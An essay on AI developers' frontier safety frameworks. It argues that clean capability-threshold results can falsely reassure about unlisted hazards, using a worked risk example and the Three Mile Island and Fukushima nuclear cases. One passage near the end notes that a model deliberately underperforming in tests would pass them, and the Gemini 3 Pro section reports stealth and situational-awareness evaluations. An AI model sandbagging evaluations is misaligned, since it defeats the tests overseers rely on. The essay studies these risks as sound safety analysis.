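# False reassurance from AI risks that fall outside every predefined threat model

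## How AI risk thresholds work and why a clean result can mislead

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which the developer says it will need stronger safeguards. The developer tests each new model against the thresholds and uses the results to decide whether to release it and with what protections. The thresholds cover only a few hazards, mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Critics argue that such a short list gives false reassurance. People learn that a model has crossed no threshold and conclude that it is safe, even though the tests covered only the listed hazards.

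METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had done so, and nine of their policies contained capability thresholds. California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now ask developers for something similar, so judging a model against a list is no longer entirely voluntary.

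### From threat model to threshold

Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what steps, with which model abilities and with what result. Developers borrowed threat modeling from cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to do it in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it. Or they can start from something a model does well and ask how somebody might misuse it.

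OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes, is based on a specific route to harm, in which a novice with basic technical training creates a biological or chemical threat that experts already know how to make. The novice's obstacle is a lack of expertise, so OpenAI set the threshold at the point where a model gives such a person meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. A hazard is listed if it has its own threshold, limit or required test, and unlisted otherwise, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

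Other industries limit risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that failures which prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. Nobody can produce comparable figures for AI, because it has no long record of accidents to count. Ability is easier to test, so developers use it as a stand-in for risk. It is an imperfect stand-in because the harm a model does also depends on how many malicious people want to use it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Nor can anybody list every path from cause to harm. Koessler and colleagues say an ideal risk model would include them all, but that developers may have to begin with a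 small number of key scenarios because AI has so many uses.

### One model, from testing to release

Google DeepMind's handling of Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025, illustrates the whole sequence. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas where the company thinks severe risk is most likely: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research carried out by AI. It treats misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a further, exploratory area. The company wrote threat models for each area. The cyber team wanted to know how much cheaper a model would make a highly damaging attack. It took at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past fifteen years, split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions, and asked specialists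 what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

Google DeepMind then ran what it calls early warning evaluations. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. It passed the alert threshold but did not reach what Google DeepMind calls a Critical Capability Level. The alert threshold is set below that level to give warning. In the weapons tests, experts tried to extract help that an attacker could not get from the web. They found that the model's answers were accurate and saved time but mostly lacked the novelty or detail that a poorly resourced group would need. The model manipulated people no better than its predecessors, and it scored well below the alert threshold on AI research tasks. It passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and 1 of 4 tests of stealth.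 Outside specialists ran their own tests, including some unstructured probing. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached none of the critical levels and was acceptable to deploy, but kept extra cyber protections because of the alert.

A result is clean when a model crosses none of the listed thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) says that the company will deem such a model's risk acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. That reasoning holds only if the listed levels together cover every scenario worth worrying about. But the company derives its critical levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so deeming the risk acceptable also requires assuming that the unforeseen and minor paths together add little. Google DeepMind does say, however, that it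 keeps looking for further areas of severe risk, that the critical levels are one component of its decision, and that its other policies deal with other risks.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that clean results mislead has four steps:

1. Threshold tests give information about listed hazards and much less about any others.
2. Unlisted hazards carry some risk.
3. The people who decide how carefully to handle a model read a clean result as a statement about its total risk.
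4. They therefore take too little care.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about coverage, and steps 3 and 4 are claims about behaviour. It is easy to prove the first two and assume that this proves the others. A single serious harm for which no threshold existed is enough to show a gap in coverage. Showing an effect on behaviour requires knowing what people did after a clean result and having some idea of what they would have done without it. A developer might know that its list has gaps and watch the model closely after release. It might also be careless for reasons unrelated to the list, such as a competitor's launch date, and use the clean result to justify a decision it had already made.

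A fairly small group makes the decisions in step 3. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Regulators, customers and journalists also read the published results, but they know less than this group about how the testers arrived at them.

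Google DeepMind's acceptance rule somewhat supports step 3, since it makes the inference from "no threshold reached" to "acceptable risk" part of company procedure. It does not support step 4. Other support tends to be predictive. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) warned of complacency and a "false sense of safety", but the warning concerned a different feature. Anthropic's early policy left its highest safety levels undefined, which might suggest that safeguards can always keep pace with ability. The warning is reasonable, but it is based on the policy's structure, not on observed complacency.

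### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 4% chance of causing severe harm through listed hazards and an independent 2% chance through unlisted ones. The chance of severe harm from at least one of the two is then 1 − (0.96 × 0.98), or about 5.9%.

Of 1,000 models like this one, 400 would have the dangerous listed ability, and each of those would have a 10% chance of leading to harm. That makes 40 expected harms per 1,000 models, the 4% above. The tests pass all 600 models that lack the ability and catch 375 of the 400 that have it, so 625 models get a clean result and 25 of those have the ability. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 40% to 4%, and the listed risk from 4% to 0.4%.

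The risk from unlisted hazards is still 2%, because nobody tested for them. The total risk is now 1 − (0.996 × 0.98), or about 2.4%. The clean result is good news, since it more than halves the estimate, but a reader who takes 0.4% as the total risk underestimates it by a factor of six. Unlisted hazards now account for about five-sixths of the total, up from a third before the tests.

In the same example, if the developer puts effective safeguards on the 375 models it caught, it prevents 37.5 expected harms. Testing would do more harm than good overall only if carelessness with the 625 models that passed caused more than 37.5 additional expected harms, which would raise their unlisted risk from 2% to over 8%. That would be a remarkable degree of carelessness. The argument for false reassurance requires only that people take the care appropriate to a 0.4% risk when the risk is 2.4%. Thresholds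 could therefore be well worth having and still leave their users overconfident.

### Three ways past a list

The simplest reason tests miss a harm is that nobody set a threshold for it. Such a harm is called an omitted hazard. Perhaps no one imagined it, or experts thought it unlikely, or they recognized it but did not know how to measure it. Companies differ in what they omit. METR's December 2025 table of threat models lists manipulation for Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA but not for Anthropic or OpenAI. A clean result from one company can therefore cover a hazard that another company's clean result does not.

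Combination risk is harm made possible by several abilities or exposures together, each below its own limit. A model with middling skill at both breaking into computers and deceiving office staff might take an intruder further than either skill would alone. Kasirzadeh points out that a family of models, each below the threshold for catastrophe, might also jointly exceed it, and that an attacker could combine models that testers have shown to be safe individually. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a slower version, which it calls "risk creep". Several developers judge a new model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. If each model adds a little, each can pass and then become part of the baseline for judging the next.

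Emergent risk arises from interaction or scale, so even a better test of a single system would not reveal it. Kasirzadeh's example is the cumulative effect of automation across many parts of society, where no single system poses a catastrophic threat. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating the interactions, but concedes that the results might carry over poorly to the real world.

Setting the limit for a listed hazard too high is a different fault from leaving a hazard off the list, and it needs a different remedy. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold shows how questions about a limit can arise. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold, and for a time the company could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Google DeepMind then revised its framework to give more weight to expected harm in the real world. On the revised measure, a later model, Gemini 3 Pro,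 did not reach the alert threshold, although the company kept its protections in place as a precaution. Laboratory trials with novices can help to show whether the new threshold is in the right place, but moving it does nothing about a hazard that has no threshold. Nor does fixing a test that fails to bring out an ability the model has, which in the worked example would mean catching fewer than 375 of the 400.

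Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about total risk that comes from scenarios missing from the analysis. In the example, it is the uncertainty about the 2%. More testing can settle whether the listed risk is nearer 4% or 5%, but nobody knows which tests would measure the unlisted risk. The usual safety margins do not cover it either. Google DeepMind leaves a margin below each critical level to allow for the limits of its threat modelling and tests, so when the evidence is unclear, it treats a model as possibly having reached the level. Because each margin is set relative to a critical level, a hazard without a level has no margin.

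### Collman, Rogero and Brewer's objection

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, centres on completeness uncertainty. It examines five policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of March 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, and three documents of February 2025 from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay, which gives the three writers' own views. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI, but most of their criticisms do not depend on that belief.

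They compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who must avoid the mines that can be detected, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the mines that cannot yet be detected. In their view, most of the frameworks attempt the first task, some make a start on the second, and the third is largely absent. They want developers to estimate total risk, including the chance that they failed to anticipate a dangerous ability and the chance that they failed to detect one, and to stop when the total exceeds the expected benefit. They base this approach on older industries, which assume that they have probably missed something important. Oil companies, for instance, separate risks they have formally documented from risks they had not expected, and investigate accidents and near misses to move risks from the second group to the first.

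Their sharpest objection concerns Anthropic, which had promised a "compelling case" that none of the threat models it left unevaluated posed a substantial amount of risk. In the same policy, the company recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues call extreme persuasion an obvious counter-example to the promise. Anthropic's limited understanding of persuasion was a poor reason to think the risk was small. They would have accepted a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion was below some stated figure.

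I would be too quick to treat this as a flat contradiction, and Anthropic has a possible way out.

The promise belongs to a requirement that begins "for each capability threshold". On a narrow reading, Anthropic undertook only to leave no substantial route unexamined within each listed area, such as weapons, and the promise did not cover persuasion. This reading makes the sentence defensible, but it also means the promise offers no assurance about hazards outside the thresholds. On either reading, a clean result under the March 2025 policy was compatible with a large risk from a hazard that Anthropic itself had named.

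The essay also bears on step 3. Collman and colleagues added words they thought were missing from the companies' sentences, so that models which "pose risks" became models which the company assesses to pose risks. They conclude that the frameworks assume, without saying so, that any risk left unaddressed is low enough to omit. This is fair evidence about wording but rather thin evidence about what people at the companies believe, since a person can write "models that pose risks" and know well that assessments go wrong. Google DeepMind's later practice of marking some models as "cannot rule out" suggests that at least some of them do know. Collman and colleagues also blame commercial pressure for the omissions. If they are right, that weakens the case for step 4, because companies under such pressure might take too little care whatever list they used.

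Putting a number on the unlisted risk may not help. Collman and colleagues say that developers should do so even if the number is a guess, and then revise it. Koessler and colleagues favour limits on risk in principle, but they think developers cannot yet rely on risk estimates, and they warn that such limits may reward whoever produces the lowest one. A developer could lower its guess for unidentified hazards from 2% to 0.2%, and nobody could show that the new number was wrong. Still, readers of a published guess would at least know that the tests left something out.

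At least three of the five frameworks have changed since the essay appeared. OpenAI replaced its framework the same month and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), was preparing another version in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists new versions from September 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic changed its policy in 2026. OpenAI has also moved some way towards what the essay asked for. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI calls that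 an aspiration and says one difficulty is the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability.

### The case for a short list

Defenders of thresholds can reply that critics misunderstand what thresholds are for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as signs that further action is warranted. A threshold takes the form "if the model reaches this level, then add these safeguards", which does not imply that a model below the level needs none. On this view, anyone who treats a clean result as proof of safety has made a logical error, which can be corrected by explaining the result better, without lengthening the list.

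Thresholds do work as triggers for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the model required stronger safeguards. Because OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand, it could not decide after seeing the results that the threshold did not matter. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without such commitments, safety decisions would become more ad hoc. Fixed thresholds also help developers avoid paying for safeguards years too early or installing them too late.

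Astra also means that one should no longer expect a clean result from a leading model. This narrows the argument but does not defeat it, because safeguards against cyberattacks address only cyberattacks. Google DeepMind states that the protections in its framework are those needed to make risk acceptable "relative just to the specific" level a model has reached. Once they are in place, the developer is in much the same position as after a clean result, with the listed hazards under control and the rest unexamined.

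The reply that a clean result means only that no trigger was met fits some documents better than others. Google DeepMind's acceptance rule treats the absence of a trigger as permission to proceed, which is the inference the reply rejects. Even the Frontier Model Forum says that capability thresholds can inform judgements about a system's safety while estimates of its risk remain uncertain. Readers who read more into a clean result have therefore had some encouragement from these documents.

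A stronger defence is that good tests are expensive, so companies can run only a limited number. For Gemini 3 Pro's weapons assessment alone, Google DeepMind used multiple-choice and open-ended questions, expert attackers, outside evaluators and early results from a randomised laboratory trial of an earlier Gemini model and other models. No company could do this for every hazard people can name. The Frontier Model Forum therefore reserves the frameworks for risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm would be severe and large-scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could strike suddenly or be impossible to reverse. Companies can manage other risks under other policies.

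The worked example partly supports this defence. The tests lowered the estimate of listed risk by 3.6 percentage points, while fully addressing every unlisted hazard could have removed only 2 points. A developer who has to choose between them should therefore start with the list. After the clean result, further work on the list can remove at most 0.4 points, so the next month might be better spent looking for hazards it omits. Concentrating on a few hazards is a good way to start, and the dispute is about whether developers stop there.

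The Frontier Model Forum's four features keep the list short, but they also tend to exclude unimagined hazards and many emergent ones. Nobody can describe a credible path for a hazard that nobody has imagined, and a harm that builds up slowly across many systems is unlikely to look sudden. The Forum says that some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts in other fields, and that the four features then help to decide whether a new risk belongs on the list. This process is sensible, but it may still exclude hazards that only the search has found.

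### Listed abilities as tripwires

The most interesting reply to step 1 is that a test for one hazard may tell us something about the others, because a model that could do great harm in an unlisted way could probably also do something on the list. OpenAI had this in mind in 2023, when its first framework, as quoted by Collman and colleagues, described the tracked categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" required for any catastrophe the company could reasonably envision. The framework also included a process for identifying unknown hazards, according to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

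OpenAI's tripwire claim is that every catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision requires at least one of the listed abilities. If that is true, a model with none of them cannot cause any of those catastrophes, however short the list is. The claim does not cover scenarios OpenAI could not reasonably envision. For those, a clean result is only indirect evidence of safety, because models weak in the listed abilities may tend to be weak in dangerous abilities generally.

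The worked example changes a good deal if unlisted harm is correlated with the listed ability. Suppose that unlisted harm comes only from the 400 models with the ability, and that each has a 5% chance of causing it. The unlisted risk before testing is still 2%. Only 4% of models with a clean result have the ability, so the unlisted risk after testing falls to 5% of 4%, or 0.2%. If only half of the unlisted risk depends on the ability, the risk falls to 1.1%.

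| Share of unlisted risk that depends on the tested ability | Listed risk after a clean result | Unlisted risk after a clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Half | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| All | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If all the unlisted hazards depend on the tested ability, a clean result cuts the total risk about tenfold, and a reader who took it as a statement about overall safety would be very nearly right. But the correlation has to be strong, because unlisted hazards still make up most of the risk until about eight-ninths of them depend on that ability.

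It is hard to say how closely a model's listed abilities track its unlisted hazards. The link must be considerable across the whole range of models, since a model too weak to write a working program is unlikely to cause a catastrophe of any kind. It looks weaker among the most capable models. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had improved significantly on one set of biology questions but showed no significant change on another, about troubleshooting virology experiments. If progress on one listed ability is a doubtful guide to progress on a closely related one, it is unlikely to be a good guide to hazards that no one has named. Gemini 3 Pro also met the alert threshold for cyberattacks while scoring far below the one for AI research, but this proves little because the company may have set one threshold higher than the other.

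Some harms need no exceptional ability and may come from the way a model treats millions of ordinary users, or from the number of copies running. For these harms, the correlation could even be negative. Suppose that all the unlisted risk lies with the 600 models that lack the listed ability, perhaps because developers release such models more widely and monitor them less. All 20 expected harms would then fall among the 625 models that pass, so a clean result would raise the estimated unlisted risk from 2% to 3.2%. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests would produce a similar effect, since the disposition that makes it dangerous would also help it pass.

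## Three Mile Island and reactor licensing against a fixed list of accidents

Decades before AI developers wrote thresholds, nuclear regulators were licensing reactors against a list of named accidents. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and, from 1975, its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), used design-basis accidents, which the regulator specifies in advance and a plant must survive without endangering the public. A company that wanted a licence calculated how its plant would behave in each accident, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It had to assume, for instance, that one important piece of safety equipment would fail just when the plant needed it. The company then compared the results with fixed limits. From 1974, for example, the metal tubes around the fuel had to stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) in accidents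 involving a loss of cooling water. If the results stayed within the limits, the plant passed this part of the review.

Regulators put accidents worse than those on their list into a category called Class 9. They considered these accidents so improbable that a company could get a licence without designing for any of them.

A short list of accidents can stand in for a long one only if a plant that survives the worst accident of a given type will also survive the milder ones. Engineers call this assumption bounding, and it failed at Three Mile Island. OpenAI's 2023 tripwire claim has a similar form, since it also draws conclusions about many untested cases from a few tests.

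### Why the large pipe break came first

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the products of fission keep decaying. The fuel stays cool enough only while water covers it, so the obvious accident to plan for was a leak. According to a *Book Review* of Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) assumed the worst case, in which the largest pipe in the cooling system suddenly broke in half. An emergency core cooling system would then have to pump in replacement water quickly.

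The AEC at first expected the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, to hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. According to the NRC's history of the period, manufacturers in the late 1960s were selling reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when operating experience extended only to about 200 megawatts. Larger cores give off more heat after shutdown, and the manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings to match. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core could breach containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on, protecting the public depended heavily on the emergency cooling system.

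In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling by draining an electrically heated model core and injecting water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was 9 inches long, against 144 inches for a real core, and it differed from a power reactor in other ways, so the result did not show that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected it, and it cast doubt on the methods used to predict such accidents. The AEC issued interim requirements in June 1971. These satisfied few people, so it held hearings that took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

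The AEC had reasons for its preoccupation with large breaks. A large break was the hardest test of the most important safeguard, which recent experiments had given people reason to doubt. The agency also had little attention to spare, because between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

Small leaks differ from large ones in more than size. A large break empties the reactor so fast that automatic equipment has to do nearly everything, but a small leak can go on for hours, during which the operators have to work out what is happening and may decide to override the equipment. A calculation that assumes the emergency pumps keep running cannot show whether a confused operator will turn them down. Training had the same gap, because the simulator on which Three Mile Island's operators practised could not reproduce the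 conditions they would face in the accident.

### The accident of 28 March 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, had held its operating licence for 13 months when the accident happened. The sequence of events below comes mostly from the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

At about 4 a.m. the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank that regulates this pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell again, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

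A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. The light depended on the electrical signal sent to the valve, not on the valve's position, so the operators did not know that the reactor was losing coolant.

The operators had no instrument for measuring the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, assuming that if the pressurizer held enough water, the vessel did too. But there was a hole at the top of the pressurizer, so water and steam pushed up towards it, and the pressurizer filled while the reactor was emptying.

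The emergency pumps came on automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and, within a few more minutes, sharply cut the flow of emergency water. They had been trained to do this because a completely full pressurizer can no longer control the pressure. The large pumps that circulate water through the reactor then began to vibrate because the pressure had dropped so far, and the operators turned those off as well. The water level fell below the top of the core and the fuel overheated. Someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one at about 6.20 a.m., more than two hours after the leak began.

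About half the core melted, according to the NRC. Some of the molten material reached the bottom of the reactor vessel, but the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* notes that most of it stayed where the core had been and that the vessel was not seriously damaged. About two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

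This last part of the story counts in favour of the list, because safeguards built for listed accidents gave real protection in an unlisted one. Engineers had designed the vessel, the containment and the emergency pumps mainly for other accidents, but the vessel and the containment still kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. AI developers can't count on such a good result, because their safeguards are so specific to each hazard.

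### What the list left out and what people already knew

Licensing had covered parts of the accident. Designers had planned for a loss of feedwater, an ordinary disturbance, and the rules required cooling calculations for pipe breaks of several sizes. The analysis did not include the whole sequence, in which a valve stuck, an instrument misled the crew and the crew then turned down the equipment that would have saved the core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, or Kemeny Commission, found that applicants had to analyse only accidents with a single failure, not those in which two components failed independently.

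The relief valve had also escaped scrutiny because it was not on a second list, of equipment labelled "safety-related". The NRC concentrated its reviews on that equipment. Anything without the label needed no licensing review or backup, did not have to be testable, and was ordinarily not subject to inspection. The relief valve had no label because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve had none because the relief valve was in front of it.

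The sequence could have been imagined, because most of it had already happened. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also interrupted the emergency water while the pressurizer was filling. The reactor was running at low power, the crew found the leak after about twenty minutes, and the core was unharmed. The NRC reported the incident to other plants under "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had cut the water.

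An NRC inspector saw the importance of what the operators had done. According to the Kemeny Commission, the inspector pressed the matter inside the agency for about five months in 1978 without effect, then met directly with two commissioners one week before the accident. They thought it serious enough to pursue. Other staff had also pointed out that the pressurizer level might mislead operators, but nobody had followed up.

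In 1976, during Three Mile Island's licensing review, the NRC's independent advisory committee recommended evaluating additional accidents, including improbable ones, before the plant began commercial operation. NRC staff classified this as a "generic" issue, meaning one that affected many plants. A plant could get its licence while generic issues remained open, and Three Mile Island got its licence two years later with this one unresolved.

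The hazard was therefore missing from the list even though it was already in the agency's own files. Completeness uncertainty includes such omissions, although the term often suggests accidents that nobody has thought of. A way for an inspector's worry to change the analysis would have helped more than trying harder to imagine new accidents.

### What the Kemeny Commission found about compliance

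President Carter appointed the Commission within weeks of the accident, and it reported in October 1979. It examined how people in the industry thought about safety as well as what their analyses omitted. One of its findings closely matches the claim about behaviour. The Commission wrote that reliance on the "safety-related" categories had caused the NRC to miss important issues and had led the industry merely to comply with regulations and "to equate that compliance with operational safety". It therefore recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, since meeting the government's did not guarantee safety.

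The Commission also reported that as early as 1975 the NRC had considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose and control accidents. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, opposed this, partly because the instruments would cover Class 9 accidents, which were outside the design basis. The requirement was still pending when the accident happened in March 1979. During the accident, the control room could not display the full range of temperatures measured in the core, which added to the confusion when the crew tried to lower the pressure.

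The Commission's findings are stronger evidence for step 3, that people read a pass as a statement about overall safety, than anything available for AI. The Commission could compel testimony, took a great deal of it, and was describing how an industry had actually behaved.

The Commission's finding gives weaker support for step 4, that people took too little care as a result. The Commission was explaining an accident that had already happened, when investigators can easily see every bad habit as a cause, and it had no similar industry without such categories for comparison. It also becomes more cautious as the finding goes on, writing only that the emphasis on labelled items "appears to interfere" with a broader concern for safety. The finding is also about a list of equipment, not the list of accidents, although the two worked in much the same way.

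The Commission recorded many other reasons for carelessness. One serving NRC commissioner thought the agency was still fundamentally geared to nurturing a growing industry. The full safety review came only after a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars on construction, which made regulators reluctant to demand major changes. Companies had a strong financial motive not to report problems that might lead to stricter rules. The Commission also thought that years without injury to the public had turned a belief that nuclear plants were safe into a conviction. Such an industry might have neglected small leaks under any system of licensing. In the dispute over instruments, for example, the trade association may have cared mostly about cost and used the design basis as a convenient argument.

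The lists were probably a contributing cause, but not the main one. People who already had reasons to stop looking for risks could justify stopping once they had covered the list.

### The Reactor Safety Study

A different method had already drawn attention to the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. The AEC commissioned the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the NRC published it in 1975. Rasmussen's team began with many possible disturbances rather than a few severe accidents. For each disturbance, it drew a branching diagram of what might happen next as each safety system worked or failed. It then estimated the probability of each branch from failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts and from estimates of how often people make mistakes.

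A design-basis analysis determines whether a plant can cope with a pipe break. The Reactor Safety Study also estimated how often pipes would break and how often the plant's response would fail. It put the frequency of the largest breaks at roughly one in 10,000 per reactor per year and that of small ones, up to about two inches across, at roughly one in 1,000. American commercial reactors had accumulated more than 400 years of operation by 1979. At the study's estimated rates, that much operation would produce about 0.04 large breaks and 0.4 small ones on average. The study concluded that small breaks and ordinary disturbances contributed more to the risk of a melted core than large breaks did, and that human error mattered a good deal.

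This counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument, that nobody can learn anything about hazards outside a list until they occur. A broader search can find some of them beforehand. The team's search did not find the exact sequence at Three Mile Island, and its diagrams were themselves a list, though a much longer one. The team had examined two plants in detail, neither of them from the manufacturer that supplied Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse.

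The study also led to unwarranted confidence. Its executive summary compared the risk of death from a hundred reactors with the risk from meteorites, and supporters of nuclear power emphasized the comparison. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. In January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. A long list of accidents can also reassure people too much, particularly when the results are reduced to a single small number.

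The NRC had the study for more than three years before the accident and kept licensing plants in much the same way, which complicates the claim about behaviour. Perhaps passing the design-basis analysis made the new information seem unnecessary. But agencies often fail to use research that would oblige them to change their procedures, so the NRC would have neglected the study to some extent even if no one had felt that the plants were safe. The method gained acceptance after the accident. The NRC calls Three Mile Island a turning point in its regulation of operating reactors, after which it paid more attention to severe accidents and human factors, and it now uses risk assessment to look for weaknesses in individual plants.

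### Procedures that start from symptoms

One remedy was to change the emergency procedures so that operators no longer had to know which kind of accident was happening. This was more interesting than adding small breaks to the list, which would have dealt only with small breaks.

The plant had a procedure for a loss of coolant in 1979, and NRC investigators concluded that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed it. But the operators had to identify the accident to know which procedure to use, and for more than two hours they did not recognise that they were losing coolant. The Kemeny Commission pointed out that they therefore did not think the procedure applied. It also called the plant's procedures inconsistent and misleading.

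The NRC struggled at first to correct the problem. Immediately after the accident, it told operators never to override automatic safety features and to run the emergency pumps regardless of the reactor vessel's pressure and temperature limits, but it soon modified these instructions. In April it told companies with reactors of this design to keep at least two of the large circulation pumps running once emergency water was flowing, and in July it told them to shut the pumps down. The NRC was drawing fixed rules from a single accident and had difficulty determining what those rules should be.

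During the 1980s plants adopted symptom-based procedures instead. The manufacturer Westinghouse developed a version in which operators keep checking six things: whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether the core is cool, whether its heat has somewhere to go, whether the reactor's cooling circuit is sound, whether the containment is sound and how much water the circuit holds. If any check shows a problem, they take a prescribed set of actions, whatever the cause. At Three Mile Island the pressure and temperature readings were enough to show that the water in the reactor had reached boiling point. A crew instructed to keep emergency water flowing in that condition could have saved the core without finding out about the valve.

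The method works because nearly all reactor accidents, which can begin in countless ways, have to pass through a few physical conditions before fuel melts, and operators can watch for those conditions. The symptoms are also a list, but one that is much more likely to be complete than a list of accidents. It is not clear that severe harm from AI has a similar bottleneck. If it does, monitoring for the bottleneck would be more useful than adding many more threat models.

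Symptom-based procedures also require working instruments, and in 2011 operators in Japan had to do without them.

### Fukushima and the wrong limit

The Fukushima Daiichi accident differs from Three Mile Island, with which it is sometimes grouped, because tsunamis were on the list. The plant's designers had assumed a maximum height and built for it. According to the report that the Japanese government submitted to the International Atomic Energy Agency in June 2011, the original licence was based on a tsunami of 3.1 metres, a figure taken from one that followed the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, raised the estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002. On 11 March 2011 the water reached 14 to 15 metres, about two and a half times the revised estimate.

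The earthquake that caused the tsunami had already cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as intended, but less than an hour later the water flooded most of them, along with much of the electrical equipment. The operators lost most of their cooling and many of their instruments, and the cores of three reactors melted.

A search for unlisted hazards would not have helped here, because the list already included tsunamis. The plant needed a better estimate of their height, and the company had one from 2008, when it calculated waves of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the calculation and asked for further study before building new defences. As at Davis-Besse, somebody had the relevant information, but it did not lead to changes at the plant. The case offers less support for false reassurance than one might expect, since the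 managers had specific grounds for doubting their own limit and still did not act.

Portable backup equipment helps both when a safety analysis omits a hazard and when it sets a limit too low. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a prolonged loss of electrical power combined with a loss of normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. Plants now keep mobile pumps, generators, hoses and cables, along with connection points for them, and the industry stores more sets at two national centres in Memphis and Phoenix. The same pump can be used after a flood, an earthquake or an event that nobody analysed.

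The portable equipment is useful only if it survives the event. When the NRC made the order a permanent rule in 2019, its commissioners voted three to two to drop a staff proposal to account for newer flood and earthquake estimates. The rule requires companies to protect the equipment against natural hazards of the size assumed in the plant's design basis. If that design basis underestimates flooding, as Fukushima's did, the plant could lose its portable pumps to the same flood that made them necessary.

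## The TGN1412 drug trial and a safety margin that missed the mechanism

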